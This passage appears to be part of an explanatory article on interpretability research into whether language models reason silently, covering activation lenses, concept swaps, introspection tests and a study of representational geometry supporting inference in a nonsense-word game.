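Nanda finds some other results harder to explain by association. In one, Claude completes a couplet whose first line ends in "night". At the start of the second line, the lens already shows "fight", and the model ends the line with "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" makes it write "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme also changes, so the model seems to use the planned ending to choose the words leading up to it.

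When Claude Opus 4.5 is given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, and finally the answer, 49. The researchers found the same order when they intervened by copying activations between runs. The evidence covers both the intermediate results and when the model uses them, as it did for the month questions, where another model added ordinary numbers before converting the sum to a month.

### Tasks that don't use the workspace

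The J-space matters for some uses of a fact but not for others. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the language represented in the J-space. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model said the Spanish passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still noticed a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text.

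They got a similar result with the length of a line. The model normally tracks how many characters it has written to break lines in the right place. Number words appeared in the lens only when the question required the model to report the length or use it for something else, such as giving the first letter of the number word. Replacing lengths in the forties with lengths in the sixties in the J-space changed the reported length from 46 to 65 and the first letter from F to S, but the model still broke its lines in the same place.

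The paper describes such tasks as automatic. But breaking a line can involve reasoning as defined here, because the model computes a length and uses it to make a further decision. The lens may therefore miss some hidden steps, particularly those in specialised parts of the network.

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version of this test, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on analogies, translation and summaries dropped well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding an answer in a passage barely changed. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it could read the intermediate results in its own text instead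 of holding them internally.

These results fit the idea that silent reasoning depends on the J-space, but general damage to the model could also hurt harder tasks more than easy ones. The language swap is better evidence because the passage and the intervention stay the same and only the task differs.

### Asking the model

A model may not accurately report whether it thought of Texas before answering "Austin", though asking it would be simpler. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who contributed to the external commentary, point to earlier work at Anthropic in which a model's account of how it added numbers had little to do with how it had added them. A model can learn from textbooks how people explain addition and repeat that explanation however it actually adds.

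Researchers can check some of a model's reports about its internal states by adding a known concept to its activations and asking the model whether it detects anything. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that Claude models could sometimes detect the concept and name it correctly, but this ability was highly unreliable and depended on the context.

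The workspace paper used a similar test. When the researchers added "lightning" to the user's message, Claude named it only at the point in its reply where it had to say what it had detected. Across many concepts, Claude named the added one in most trials. But when the researchers added nothing and began the reply with a claim to have detected a thought, the most likely next word was "elephant". That answer falsely reported an added thought, although it did reflect something in Claude's activations, since the lens had already shown "elephant" while Claude was reading the question.

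In December, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of these experiments in *LLM Introspection* and repeated several on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection. Whether this applies to the most capable models remains open, because outsiders can't examine their activations. Shiller wants the researchers with access to show that those models are different.

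The bridge swaps don't depend on this dispute, because they measure the model's answer to a factual question, not its account of its own thinking. The finding that a model can name an added concept shows that the concept can influence the model's report, but the model may not be observing its own state when it produces that report.

### Can a better arrangement improve inference?

An arrangement can't show reasoning by itself, but it might make some kinds of reasoning easier. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, tested this with a game about nonsense words. For each word, the model has to choose left or right, and a hidden context determines which is correct:

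| Word | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| baf | left | right |
| teq | right | left |
| zir | left | right |
| dru | right | left |

The context changes every 15 to 32 turns without warning. If "baf" has just gone with "right" instead of "left", a model that inferred a change of context would switch its answer for "teq" before seeing it again, while a model that had learned four separate links would have to relearn the other words one by one. Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if the model did better than chance on the first word it had not yet seen since the change. Eleven open Llama and Qwen models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, showed inference in 16.2% of sessions.

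The researchers expected inference to work best when changing context moves the activation for every word in the same direction. If "baf" moves from (1, 0) to (1, 2) and "teq" from (3, 0) to (3, 2), both move by (0, 2), so a classifier that learned to recognise the context from "baf" would also work for "teq". In sessions with inference, a classifier trained on two of the words identified the context for the other two 85% of the time, compared with 75% in sessions without it. The words were almost equally easy to identify in both kinds of session.

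The researchers then trained the models to make these differences more parallel, without training them to predict the next word. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%, and accuracy on the first new word rose from 45% to 63%. Training only the lower layers had little effect, while training the middle or higher layers raised accuracy by 17 and 21 percentage points, respectively. This goes further than the usual comparison between geometry and behaviour, because the researchers changed the geometry and the behaviour improved.

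But the training supplied labels as well as a shape. It sorted activations by the true context, the correct response and the reward to decide which differences should be parallel. The models could have learned to recognise the contexts from these labels, with the parallel directions as a side effect. Repeating the training with scrambled labels would test this, because it would impose an equally regular shape on the wrong groups.

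A model could also answer correctly in this game by association within the prompt. Earlier in the session, "baf right" and "teq left" appeared in the same stretches of text, so the model could copy its answer from a stretch that matches the latest turn. A new word would make the test stricter. If the model has seen "mup" only in context 1, where the answer is left, there is no earlier "mup right" to copy. To choose "right" after a switch, it has to apply the rule that every answer reverses.

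### Chains of association

Someone who favours the structured-association reading can accept the results of the bridge swaps and still object to calling the process reasoning. On this view, Dallas activates Texas, and Texas and "capital" together activate Austin, through associations learned from text. Replacing Texas with California would then produce Sacramento, as it does in Claude.

Even if this objection is right, the model still takes two steps, which is enough for reasoning in the narrow sense used here. People also rely on memorised links when they reason, as when they recall that 7 × 8 is 56 before adding 2. The swaps don't show how freely the model can combine its links, or whether it can do so in cases unlike those in its training text.

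Systematic tests would use every combination of a set of places and relations. A model that can find the state containing a city and the capital of a state should be able to combine the two for nearly any city whose state it can name. If it succeeded only for well-known pairs, that would suggest it had learned particular chains. The swaps between countries, months, animals and numbers begin to test this, but they succeeded 40% to 53% of the time, which doesn't establish a general ability, partly because the lens may have caused some of the failures.

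Novel problems make it harder for a model to recall the whole answer. If each of the four numbers in the arithmetic example can be anything from 1 to 100, there are 100 million versions of the problem, and few of them can have appeared in the training text. The sequence of 21, 42 and 49 is stronger evidence of flexible reasoning than correctly naming a famous capital, although the model could still have memorised each small sum. To test reasoning about facts in a similar way, researchers could invent countries, put their cities and capitals in separate parts of a prompt, and swap the bridge.

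Negated questions can help distinguish reasoning from association because the two can lead to opposite answers. Suppose a model is asked which city, Austin or Sacramento, is not the capital of the state containing Dallas. The correct answer is Sacramento. After researchers swap Texas for California inside the model, it should answer Austin if it reasons from the swapped state, because Sacramento is now the capital to exclude. If the swap merely made "Sacramento" more likely, the answer would stay the same. It would also stay the same if the swap failed altogether, so researchers should use only states for which the swap already works on the question without "not".
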